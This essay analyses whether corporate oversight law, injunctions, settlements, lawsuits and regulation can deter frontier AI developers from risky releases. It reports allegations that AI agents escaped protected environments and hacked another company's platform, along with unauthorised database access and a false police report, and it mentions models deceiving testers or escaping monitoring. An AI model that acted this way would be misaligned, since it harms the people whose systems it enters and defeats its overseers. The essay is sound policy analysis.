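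But the risks that produce the most lawsuits may not be the ones that could do the most harm. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of another $1.5 billion copyright settlement, its expected cost is $150 million a year. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, the developer's expected payment was at most $100 million a year, although the expected harm to the public was $1 billion. A board that ranked its risks by expected legal cost would put copyright first.

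The oil company BP made a related mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly measured accidents such as slips and falls, which have different causes from explosions. Likewise, a developer that eliminated its copyright claims and chatbot lawsuits could still know very little about whether its models might escape monitoring.

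The most informative small incidents, such as a model deceiving its testers or breaking into a real system during a test, are those that share a cause with a catastrophe. These usually cost the company almost nothing, so they rarely lead to a lawsuit. AI-enabled cyberattacks are the main exception because they can be expensive enough to sue over. They are also informative, since a filter that fails against ordinary criminals will probably fail against an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid.

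## Can a court act before harm occurs?

Delaware's Court of Chancery can issue orders to prevent harm, a form of equitable relief, even when a company's charter protects its directors from damages. Preventing a disaster would be far more useful than awarding damages afterward, especially for the largest disasters, when the developer may be bankrupt and the courts may have closed. But a shareholder would probably fail to block a release that broke no law. An order forbidding a release until the company meets a specific legal requirement is more realistic, though even that would be hard to get in time.

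### What an injunction requires

An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. A trial can take years, so a plaintiff who needs help quickly asks for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. In Delaware the plaintiff has to show:

- a reasonable likelihood of winning at trial;
- a threat of irreparable injury, meaning harm that a later payment couldn't make good;
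- that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it.

A strong showing on one point can make up for a marginal showing on another, but not for a complete failure.

Catastrophic AI risk fits the second requirement unusually well, because no payment could compensate for the destruction of the company. The third may also help, because a judge comparing the harms can consider the public interest, and so could weigh deaths that don't count as the company's loss in a damages claim.

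The exculpation clause doesn't by itself prevent an injunction. Delaware's statute lets a charter limit directors' liability only for "monetary damages", which an injunction doesn't impose. In principle, a shareholder seeking only an injunction could therefore argue that the directors breached their duty of care because they were grossly negligent in approving a release without informing themselves.

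In practice, the shareholder loses most of this advantage, because she still has to show that the directors couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a claim covered by an exculpation clause doesn't disqualify directors from making that decision. Directors who were merely careless would owe no damages under such a clause, so the shareholder again has to allege bad faith. Shareholders don't have to show that the directors couldn't decide fairly when they sue over their own loss, such as over the price in a merger. That is one reason most of Delaware's well-known injunction cases concern mergers.

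### The merger that went ahead

One of those cases led to the Massey ruling of 2011. After the mine explosion, Massey agreed to sell itself for $8.5 billion to Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better safety record. The merger would transfer the oversight claims against Massey's directors to Alpha. Massey's board had never tried to value those claims, so shareholders asked the court to block the merger.

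Strine refused the injunction, although he thought the claims had some force and called the board's failure to value them "regrettable". If the directors had sold the company too cheaply, shareholders could sue for the difference later or ask a court to appraise their shares. Both options were difficult, but they could compensate shareholders with money, so the injury wasn't irreparable. Shareholders were also due to vote on the merger the next day, and he saw little reason to take that choice away from them. He also didn't think the claims were worth much compared with the price of the whole company. The shareholders' expert put Massey's losses at $900 million to $1.4 billion, but the defendants' insurance covered only $95 million.

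Neither of Strine's main reasons would apply to a dangerous model, because shareholders don't vote on releases and nobody could compensate them for a civilization-scale event. But the Massey shareholders wanted to protect a claim for money over an explosion that had already happened, not to make a mine safer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how he would have treated a request to close a mine.

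Strine also thought the oversight claims should wait until the miners' families and the regulators had finished their cases, because no one would know what Massey had lost until then. Waiting makes sense for damages, but a court would have to issue an order meant to prevent a disaster before there were any victims to sue. Waiting also didn't help Massey's shareholders, whose case sat on hold for five years after the merger before the court took up the directors' motions to dismiss it, according to Justia.

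### Getting to court in time

Delaware courts don't rule on hypothetical disputes. If a board is still debating a release, there is no decision for a judge to review. If the board has ignored a warning, the directors may already have breached their duty, but a shareholder who sues still has to show that the injury is imminent. Few judges would call an injury imminent when the chance of a serious incident within a year is 1%.

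The shareholder could answer that an irreversible step is imminent, even if the disaster isn't. Delaware judges sometimes stop a merger before it closes because they can't easily separate the two companies afterwards. Similarly, a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can never get them back. An injunction is therefore easier to justify against publishing the weights than against selling access to the model over the internet, where a judge can wait because the developer can withdraw access later.

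Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for weighing the harms in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a federal case. A court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses, and *Hd* is the harm to the defendant if the court agrees. In a derivative suit both harms fall on the company. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and a release has a 1% chance of destroying it, *Hp* is $10 billion. If delay would cost $500 million, the formula favours an injunction whenever *P* is above about 5%. Delaware judges don't use this formula and would want a much better chance of success than 5%. They would also have to accept the 1% estimate, which the directors would dispute.

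The main obstacle to acting before harm occurs is that shareholders don't know enough in time. Courts can rule quickly, and Strine ruled five days after the parties submitted the Massey case. But a company has five business days to answer a shareholder's request for its records, and a dispute over the request can take months. Outsiders often first hear of a model on the day it is released. At Anthropic, even the board normally learns of release decisions only after they are made.

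Delaware's rules also require the plaintiff to post security before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. In *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to base the amount on a reasonable estimate of the possible loss. Judges have some discretion, but few pension funds would pledge anything close to $500 million to delay a model.

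### Three orders a shareholder might seek

An order to **halt a release** could come quickly, because a judge can forbid something before trial. But under the Goldman Sachs ruling, the board decides how much lawful risk to take. The judge would also have to decide when the model had become safe enough to release. That would be close to running the company, and it would mean ruling on filter tests and monitoring methods without technical staff.

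A shareholder could ask a court to order the company to build a reporting system. Directors already have a duty to try to have one, so the judge wouldn't need to decide how dangerous the model is. But the order would make the company do something new, and the Delaware Supreme Court held in *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami* (2014) that a judge can issue that kind of injunction only after a trial or on undisputed facts. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times. A shareholder would also rarely find a board with no system at all, because large developers already have safety committees.

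**An order to obey a statute** is the most plausible of the three if the shareholder asks for something specific. In the earlier example of a lawbreaking board, the chief lawyer warned in a memo that a promised shutdown control wasn't ready. A shareholder who saw that memo in time could ask the judge to forbid the release until the control worked. Because the order would only forbid an action, the judge could issue it before a trial. The framework would set the standard, and anyone could check whether the company had met it. Directors who had knowingly approved a violation could hardly decide fairly whether the company should sue them.

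The company could escape even this order by openly dropping the promise, as SB 53 allows. The shareholder would also need to show irreparable injury. Money can easily compensate for a $1 million fine, so she would have to connect the missing control to the disaster itself. The directors would also argue that only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. She could reply that she was enforcing their duty to keep the company within the law, not seeking a penalty.

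### Reforms by agreement

Shareholders have won more changes through settlements than through court orders. A company can agree to reforms that no court would impose, and neither side has to prove anything about the directors' state of mind.

In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit alleging that its leaders had exposed it to antitrust liability. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. It also promised a separate board committee, a group of senior vice-presidents to oversee regulatory issues and report to the chief executive, and a group of product managers and compliance specialists. The commitment averages $50 million a year, equal to a little over an hour of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. No public measure yet shows whether the reforms have reduced violations, and the amount spent wouldn't show it either.

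Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX went further by setting requirements for the board itself. As well as the ombudsperson programme, the company agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The evidence on the settlement's effect is mixed. The safety committee met often and reacted quickly after the door-plug accident. But in February 2024, more than two years after the settlement, an expert panel set up under an act of Congress described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. It also found that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

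Massey's record is worse. In 2008 it settled an earlier derivative suit in West Virginia by creating a board committee on safety and the environment, which had to report to the directors quarterly. In 2009 regulators issued 10,653 safety citations and orders at its mines, the most in its history, and the explosion followed in April 2010. Citations had been rising every year since 2005, before the committee existed, and tougher inspections may explain part of the increase. Still, Strine noted that the board's efforts did not extend to Blankenship or other top managers. A similar committee at an AI developer would achieve little if it could receive reports about a dangerous release but couldn't overrule a chief executive who wanted to proceed.

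All three settlements came from suits over harm the company had allegedly already suffered, so they could prevent only later failures. A developer has little reason to settle before a first incident.

### Suits by people who own no shares

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also describes unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

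The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want it to bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

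These plaintiffs avoid most of the obstacles facing shareholders. They don't have to show what any director knew or that a developer lost money, and no board can take over their claim. But California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument, provided the group hadn't diverted the resources to the lawsuit itself.

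The order itself would be harder to win. The developers can argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in SB 53 and chose to require published frameworks and incident reports instead of imposing a ban. California judges may also decline an unfair competition case if the order would make them do a regulator's job, and policing a freeze on five developers looks very much like regulation. The July incident shows that AI agents can do real damage without being instructed to, so the danger isn't purely speculative, but the incident is much weaker evidence that mass casualties are imminent. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on systems connected to the internet, would fit the evidence better.

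States have asked for narrower orders. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the motion, he called this a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction, because OpenAI's leaders had asked for government limits (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to children and misleading claims about safety. Some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*).

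Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the state filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the hacking incidents. The pause could weaken Florida's case, because a judge may see no urgent need to forbid something the company has already stopped.

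State officials can generally get an injunction more easily than private plaintiffs can. In California, if a government body is likely to prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A state also doesn't need to show that it has lost money.

A court order to slow AI development might suit some developers, because following it is legally safer than agreeing with competitors to slow down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

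### What two attorneys general secured from OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more influence over OpenAI than over its rivals because a nonprofit controls it, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation in exchange for commitments. On safety and security, directors of the operating company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

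Most boards would be protected by the defence that they lawfully accepted some danger in return for revenue. The first commitment removes that defence for OpenAI's directors, because an attorney general could argue that they broke their promise by considering the revenue at all. The state wouldn't need to find a shareholder or wait for the company to lose money.

But the committee, not the attorneys general, has the power to halt a release. If the committee let a dangerous model through, the attorneys general would have to sue, and they would need evidence of what the directors had considered. They would also have to learn of the danger in time, which may be difficult if OpenAI itself takes days to discover that its agents have escaped.

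No charity controls Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the attorneys general had no comparable opportunity to bargain with them. Delaware law lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but a judge would be very unlikely to dissolve a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to stop one model.

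## Does the threat of liability change what boards do?

Courts can rarely stop a dangerous release in time, so oversight law protects the public mainly if the fear of a later suit makes directors more careful now. Outside directors have very little money at stake, so if the law changes what boards do about catastrophic risk, it probably does so through reputation, lawyers' advice and the unpleasantness of being sued. There is little good evidence on how strong those effects are.

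### One director's expected cost

Three quantities determine what an outside director can expect to pay:

- *p* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year.
- *s* is the chance that somebody can then sue and that the court finds the director acted in bad faith.
- *L* is the director's personal loss after insurance.

The director's expected cost is *p* × *s* × *L*. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example of a developer's own liability, *s* is 5% and *L* is $5 million. The expected cost is then 0.0001 × 0.05 × $5 million, or $25 a year.

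All three numbers are assumptions, and the last two are probably too high. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counts 21 trial court rulings on motions to dismiss oversight claims after the 2019 Blue Bell decision. Judges let the claim proceed in four of the first nine. But surviving a motion to dismiss is much easier than proving bad faith, which Bloomberg Law called "seemingly insurmountable" even after the Blue Bell trial. The 5% also has to account for the chance that no court or company survives a catastrophe. Insurers paid all of the largest oversight settlements, so an outside director's personal loss is usually zero.

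| Assumption changed | *p* | *s* | *L* | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $5 million | $25 |
| Catastrophe is far more likely | 1 in 100 | 5% | $5 million | $2,500 |
| Courts are far stricter | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $5 million | $250 |
| Director is a billionaire | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 billion | $5,000 |
| Courts don't survive | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | $5 million | $0 |
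| Smaller incident, mostly insured | 1 in 20 | 5% | $100,000 | $250 |

Outside directors of the largest American companies typically earn more than $300,000 a year, so even $2,500 is less than 1% of their pay.

The incentive to prevent a catastrophe is smaller still. If delaying a model would halve *p*, the delay saves the director $12.50 a year in expected liability. If the director owns $2 million of the company's shares and the delay lowers their price by 1%, the director loses $20,000. On these numbers, the yearly probability of catastrophe would have to reach 16% before the saving in liability matched the loss on the shares.

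### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious omission from this estimate is the chance that a catastrophe kills the director. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If a director values their own life at that amount, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying is worth $1,300 a year, 52 times the expected cost of the lawsuit. A director who ignores the risk of death is unlikely to act on the risk of being sued. But a director who thinks a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model may believe that delaying their own company's release would make them little safer, and the law doesn't change that belief.

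A director's reputation can suffer without a finding of bad faith. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth*, studied outside directors of companies that investors had sued for fraud. The directors were no more likely than usual to leave the sued company's board, but they lost seats on other boards, and lost more when the alleged fraud was worse. Brochet and Srinivasan (2014), in *Accountability of Independent Directors*, examined securities class actions from 1996 to 2010. Investors named only about 11% of the independent directors as defendants. Those directors received significantly fewer votes from shareholders and were more likely than their colleagues to leave.

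Suppose a serious but survivable incident has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, and an outside director then has a 20% chance of losing another board seat that would have paid $300,000 a year for three more years. The expected loss is $3,600 a year. This estimate rests on guesses, but it suggests that reputation matters far more to an outside director than damages do.

Lawsuits also take time. Meta's shareholders began their case seven years before its trial, and Blue Bell's directors faced theirs more than a decade after the outbreak. Insurance pays the lawyers, but it doesn't spare directors from depositions or the embarrassment of old emails. DLA Piper notes that Meta's settlement spared both Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, its former chief operating officer, from testifying. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much either of them valued that.

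Lawyers warn boards about liability even when those boards haven't been sued. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) advised other directors to consider reviewing their monitoring and reporting, even though Boeing's directors had won in August 2026. A ruling can therefore lead boards to change their practices even when the shareholders lose.

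Apart from the fear of death, all of these pressures depend on the company, the courts and the director's career surviving. So they give a director reason to worry about an AI-enabled cyberattack that costs $3 billion, but hardly any extra reason to worry about a civilization-scale event.

### Have oversight rulings changed boards?

There is very little direct evidence on whether oversight rulings changed boards' committees, minutes or disclosures, and even less on whether they made any product safer. This is hard to study because a Delaware ruling applies to every Delaware company on the same day, leaving no unaffected Delaware companies for comparison. Companies in other states are a poor comparison because the same law firms give them much the same advice.

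Langevoort (2018), in *Caremark and Compliance*, describes a debate over whether the 1996 *Caremark* ruling caused the growth of corporate compliance programmes. Under the ruling, shareholders would find it very hard to win damages from directors, so the threat of liability was weak. Federal law was also already encouraging companies to adopt these programmes. Since 1991, for example, federal sentencing guidelines had offered lower fines to convicted companies with effective compliance programmes.

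Commentators often predict that a ruling will change behaviour. Bloomberg Law, for example, suggested that the January 2026 decision on sexual misconduct could encourage companies to clean up toxic workplaces. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether the decision has had that effect.

Researchers know more about derivative suits in general. *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (Ferris, Jandik, Lawless and Makhija, 2007) compared companies' boards before and after shareholders sued and found that the proportion of outside directors rose. However, companies in trouble often change their boards anyway. *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (Erickson, 2010) examined derivative suits in federal courts and found that settlements more often brought governance reforms than money, but this doesn't show whether the reforms worked.

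A better test comes from laws that made derivative suits harder to bring. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states, not including Delaware, began requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue before filing any derivative suit themselves. The states acted in different years, so researchers could compare changes at companies under the new laws with changes at companies in states that had not yet acted.

*Governance by Litigation* (Appel, 2019) found that companies in these states adopted more rules that protect managers from shareholders. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2021) found that they also spent more on research and produced more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. The threat of derivative suits seems to affect how companies behave. It may make them less adventurous in research, which for a frontier developer could mean fewer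 dangerous experiments, less safety research or both. Neither study measured rare disasters, and both covered derivative suits of every kind, not only oversight claims.

### Insurers that set prices but rarely inspect

An insurer that expects to pay for directors' failures could try to prevent them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith investigated whether D&O insurers do this. By the time they published their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they had interviewed more than a hundred underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in the business.

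They found that insurers try to price the quality of a company's governance. Underwriters study the company's accounts, meet its executives and try to judge its "culture" and "character", such as whether its pay scheme rewards recklessness and whether its chief executive seems to feel exempt from rules. John Core (2000) had found that in Canada, where companies disclosed what they paid for D&O cover, those with weaker governance paid higher premiums.

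Baker and Griffith found that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers do almost nothing to monitor a company after selling it a policy. They seldom require a board to change how it works, and companies rarely ask for their advice. Managers choose the insurer and want protection without interference, so an insurer that imposed conditions could lose the customer to one that didn't. Higher premiums could still encourage better oversight, but Baker and Griffith doubted that they had much effect, because the premium is a small expense for a large company. They proposed making American companies disclose their D&O premiums and limits so that investors could see how insurers judged each company's risk.

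Insurers would find a frontier developer especially hard to monitor. An underwriter can compare a company's accounts with thousands of others, but has no record of AI catastrophes against which to judge a developer's safety tests. An insurer with $25 million at stake also has little reason to pay for an expensive technical inspection. Aneiros and Woody (2023) argue in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* that oversight rulings put added pressure on D&O cover. So far some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it, which gives them even less reason to inspect.

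### Can a suit deter without a verdict?

Roy Shapira, a law professor at Reichman University in Israel, is the leading defender of the view that oversight suits affect behaviour even when directors pay nothing. His *A New Caremark Era* (2021) dates a shift towards stricter oversight duties to June 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided the Blue Bell case. Much of the change came from judges giving shareholders better access to internal records. Shareholders used the records to write complaints detailed enough to survive dismissal, and journalists, regulators and other investors then learned from the complaints what the directors had known.

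On this view, much of a lawsuit's effect comes from the information it produces. Shapira (2025) argues in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that procedural rules in oversight cases have a disproportionate effect on corporate behaviour. If that is right, Delaware may have weakened deterrence more by narrowing shareholders' access to company records in 2025 than it would have by slightly changing the bad faith test. *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, similarly describes much of the doctrine's force as "soft" because it works through social norms and shareholder pressure.

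In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) uses all the Delaware oversight cases since 1996 to argue that the supposed revolution in oversight duties is "more rhetoric than reality". He accepts that a seemingly stricter duty has changed what boards do, but Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable under it.

Shapira doesn't claim that directors often lose in court, so Shiman's findings weaken Shapira's view less than they seem to. A count of court decisions can show how seldom judges impose liability, but not whether the threat of it makes directors read their briefing papers more carefully. The disagreement is about what boards will do once they understand how small the risk is. Better research on the odds of a verdict could make boards less cautious if their caution depends on overestimating that risk, but the odds hardly matter if boards are cautious because of reputation.

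Stephen Bainbridge of UCLA worries that directors' duty of oversight will become too broad. In *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009), written after the financial crisis, he argued that taking risks and managing them are too closely connected for judges to review one without the other. A court that punished directors for poor risk management would soon be punishing them for business decisions that turned out badly. *Red Flags and Caremark*, an article in a student journal, quotes his concern that oversight duties could "swallow the whole of corporate law". The article adds that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already regulate the companies concerned, so courts are asking directors to do the regulators' job.

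Bainbridge's objection is strongest when a board accepts a lawful risk, and Delaware courts have largely adopted it for such cases. It is weaker in one respect for a frontier AI developer, because no federal agency approves AI models before release as the FDA approves drugs. If directors leave oversight to a regulator, it may not happen.

I find Shapira's mechanism plausible for incidents that leave a surviving company and written records. But it relies on other people learning about the failure afterwards, so a board that fears only exposure can protect itself by leaving little evidence.

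### Writing less down

An oversight claim is much stronger when someone has warned the directors in writing. A company can respond to this legal risk by fixing the problem or by making sure nobody writes such a warning.

General Motors shows how far the second response can go. For about a decade, the company sold cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. In his 2014 report to the company's board, the lawyer Anton Valukas found that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, although nobody could name a lawyer who had said so. In a training presentation, GM had also told staff to avoid certain words, for example by writing "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem".

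GM's shareholders then brought an oversight suit in Delaware, which Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed in 2015. The directors had not known about the defective switches until shortly before the 2014 recall, and he saw no bad faith, only a reporting system that had worked badly. People had kept driving the cars while employees stayed quiet about the switches. The employees were probably worried about product liability suits rather than protecting directors, but their silence protected the directors too.

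A frontier developer's staff could learn the same habits. They might report a bad test result by phone, or send it to a lawyer so that the company can claim privilege and withhold it from plaintiffs. SB 53 makes this harder at large developers because directors must receive employees' reports of serious danger at least quarterly, but the requirement doesn't help if employees have learned not to file reports.

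### Good minutes and nervous directors

The formula for the director's expected cost also shows why boards might put records ahead of safety. Suppose thorough minutes would cut *s* from 5% to 0.5% without making the model any safer. The director's expected cost would fall from $25 to $2.50. Delaying the model until *p* has halved would reduce it only to $12.50, and would be far more expensive for the company than keeping thorough minutes.

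Law firms' advice is consistent with this. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* points out that strong records can help directors even before a suit, when shareholders first ask to inspect them. A Wachtell Lipton memo on CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a good-faith oversight system that is "appropriately documented" as a bulwark against liability. This is sound legal advice, and a board that follows it honestly may well catch dangers. But the threat of liability gives directors a reason to produce the documents whether or not the board catches anything, which is the problem Krawiec described as cosmetic compliance.

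The law may also direct boards' attention to the wrong danger. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a ruling about the investment firm B. Riley. The Court of Chancery explained that oversight duties concern a company's internal compliance, not detecting misconduct by third parties. That holds even if the third party could cost the company a great deal. A board that followed this priority would spend more time checking whether its own staff obey the safety framework than asking how terrorists might use the model.

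Liability may also deter people from joining boards, and those it deters will tend to be the ones who take the danger most seriously. A candidate who puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected cost of $2,500, while one who puts it at one in a million would calculate 25 cents. Neither sum would stop many people from accepting a well-paid job, but fear of being sued often has little to do with the expected cost.

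Sitting directors may leave when they see trouble coming. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, found that after an independent director left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their accounts or face a shareholder suit. They also looked at directors who had died, to check whether losing a director caused these problems. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they expected bad news. The directors might have been protecting their reputations rather than their savings, but the board still lost someone who had noticed a problem.

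### Charging people before the disaster

Delaware could try to strengthen the threat of liability by making bad faith easier to prove, but companies might then reincorporate in Texas or Nevada. Frank Favia, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), expected Delaware to lose some of its advantage over those states if a ruling for the Blue Bell shareholders made directors' jobs harder. Legislators and regulators have other tools, several with a longer record in banking.

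Suppose a regulator could fine each director $200,000 for approving a release without tests the law requires, insurance couldn't cover the fine, and the regulator would detect one violation in four. Each violation would then have an expected cost of $50,000 per director, 2,000 times the $25 in the earlier calculation, because the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. SB 53's fines fall on the company, not its directors.

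There is good historical evidence that personal exposure to losses affects risk-taking. In nineteenth-century New England, bankers could lose much of their household's wealth if their bank failed. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks run by men who had married before and after these laws. Banks whose managers were protected borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest for bankers with rich wives. But bank failures were fairly ordinary, and managers could imagine one happening to them. A similar threat might have less effect on directors who consider an AI catastrophe nearly impossible.

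Bank regulators have tried to ensure that individuals pay their own penalties. British rules bar financial companies from insuring their staff against regulators' fines, and American banks may not buy insurance that covers civil penalties against their directors. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

**Deferred pay.** Executives who have already cashed out have less to lose if the company fails. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the company's collapse in 2008. The top five at Lehman Brothers took about $1 billion over the same period. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) found that after British regulators began requiring banks to defer bonuses, the banks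 contributed less risk to the financial system, but more of their chief executives left.

Paying people in shares doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis. Shares can rise without limit if a gamble succeeds but can't fall below zero if it fails. For a frontier developer, a fixed sum payable in ten years only if no serious incident has occurred would be a better incentive for caution. It could be withheld after a disaster that develops too slowly to affect a yearly bonus, but losing it wouldn't matter to anyone after a civilization-scale event.

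**Signed certifications.** Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. When the SEC first ordered large companies to do this, Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their executives signed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no share-price reaction among a broader group of companies. Share prices reflect what investors learned, not whether the reports became more accurate. Prosecutors also have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the certification law, was acquitted in 2005.

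A safety certification would still fill a gap in oversight law. A director who had personally certified that the required tests were complete could hardly say later that nobody had raised the subject. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order already requires Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that Meta is running its privacy programme. The statement must be checkable, such as whether a named test took place, because nobody can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe.

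**Compulsory insurance.** Insurers that monitor boards poorly may do better with physical hazards they can inspect. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan closed a state fund that paid for clean-ups, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old or badly equipped tanks. Costly leaks then fell by more than 20%. But these insurers had seen thousands of leaks and knew which kinds of tank tended to leak. With AI, insurers could learn this way about common failures such as data breaches long before they could price the risk of a catastrophe.

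Under direct regulation, a supervisor can examine a company before anything goes wrong, without a shareholder lawsuit or proof of bad faith. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that don't. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, with no loss of growth or profit.

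Supervision can also fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and Pace and Trautman (2025), in *Financial Institution D&O Liability After Caremark and McDonald's*, report that the collapse was blamed in congressional hearings on both ineffective regulators and managers' poor control of risk. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the number at similar banks, and had not forced it to act on them. The threat of liability did not prevent the collapse either, although the bank's directors faced a greater threat than a frontier developer's do, because federal law lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sue the directors of a failed bank for gross negligence. The agency sued 17 of the bank's former directors and officers in January 2025.

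The FTC fined Meta $5 billion and required an independent privacy committee on its board. Defendants in the shareholders' suit said the company had since invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. The suit itself brought $190 million and changes to Meta's whistleblower programme, its standards for directors' independence and its insider-trading policies, according to *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, a law firm on the shareholders' side. Spending is a poor measure of privacy, and the $8 billion figure comes from people defending themselves, but the regulator plainly had a larger effect on what Meta did than the suit.

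The FTC's fine may also have been crucial in getting the suit past a motion to dismiss, one lawyer told Bloomberg Law. *Federalizing Caremark* (2022) argues that shareholders could routinely use federal agencies' findings as evidence of failed oversight. If an AI regulator inspected models and sent its findings to boards, companies would find it much harder to avoid written warnings, since they couldn't stop the regulator from sending them.
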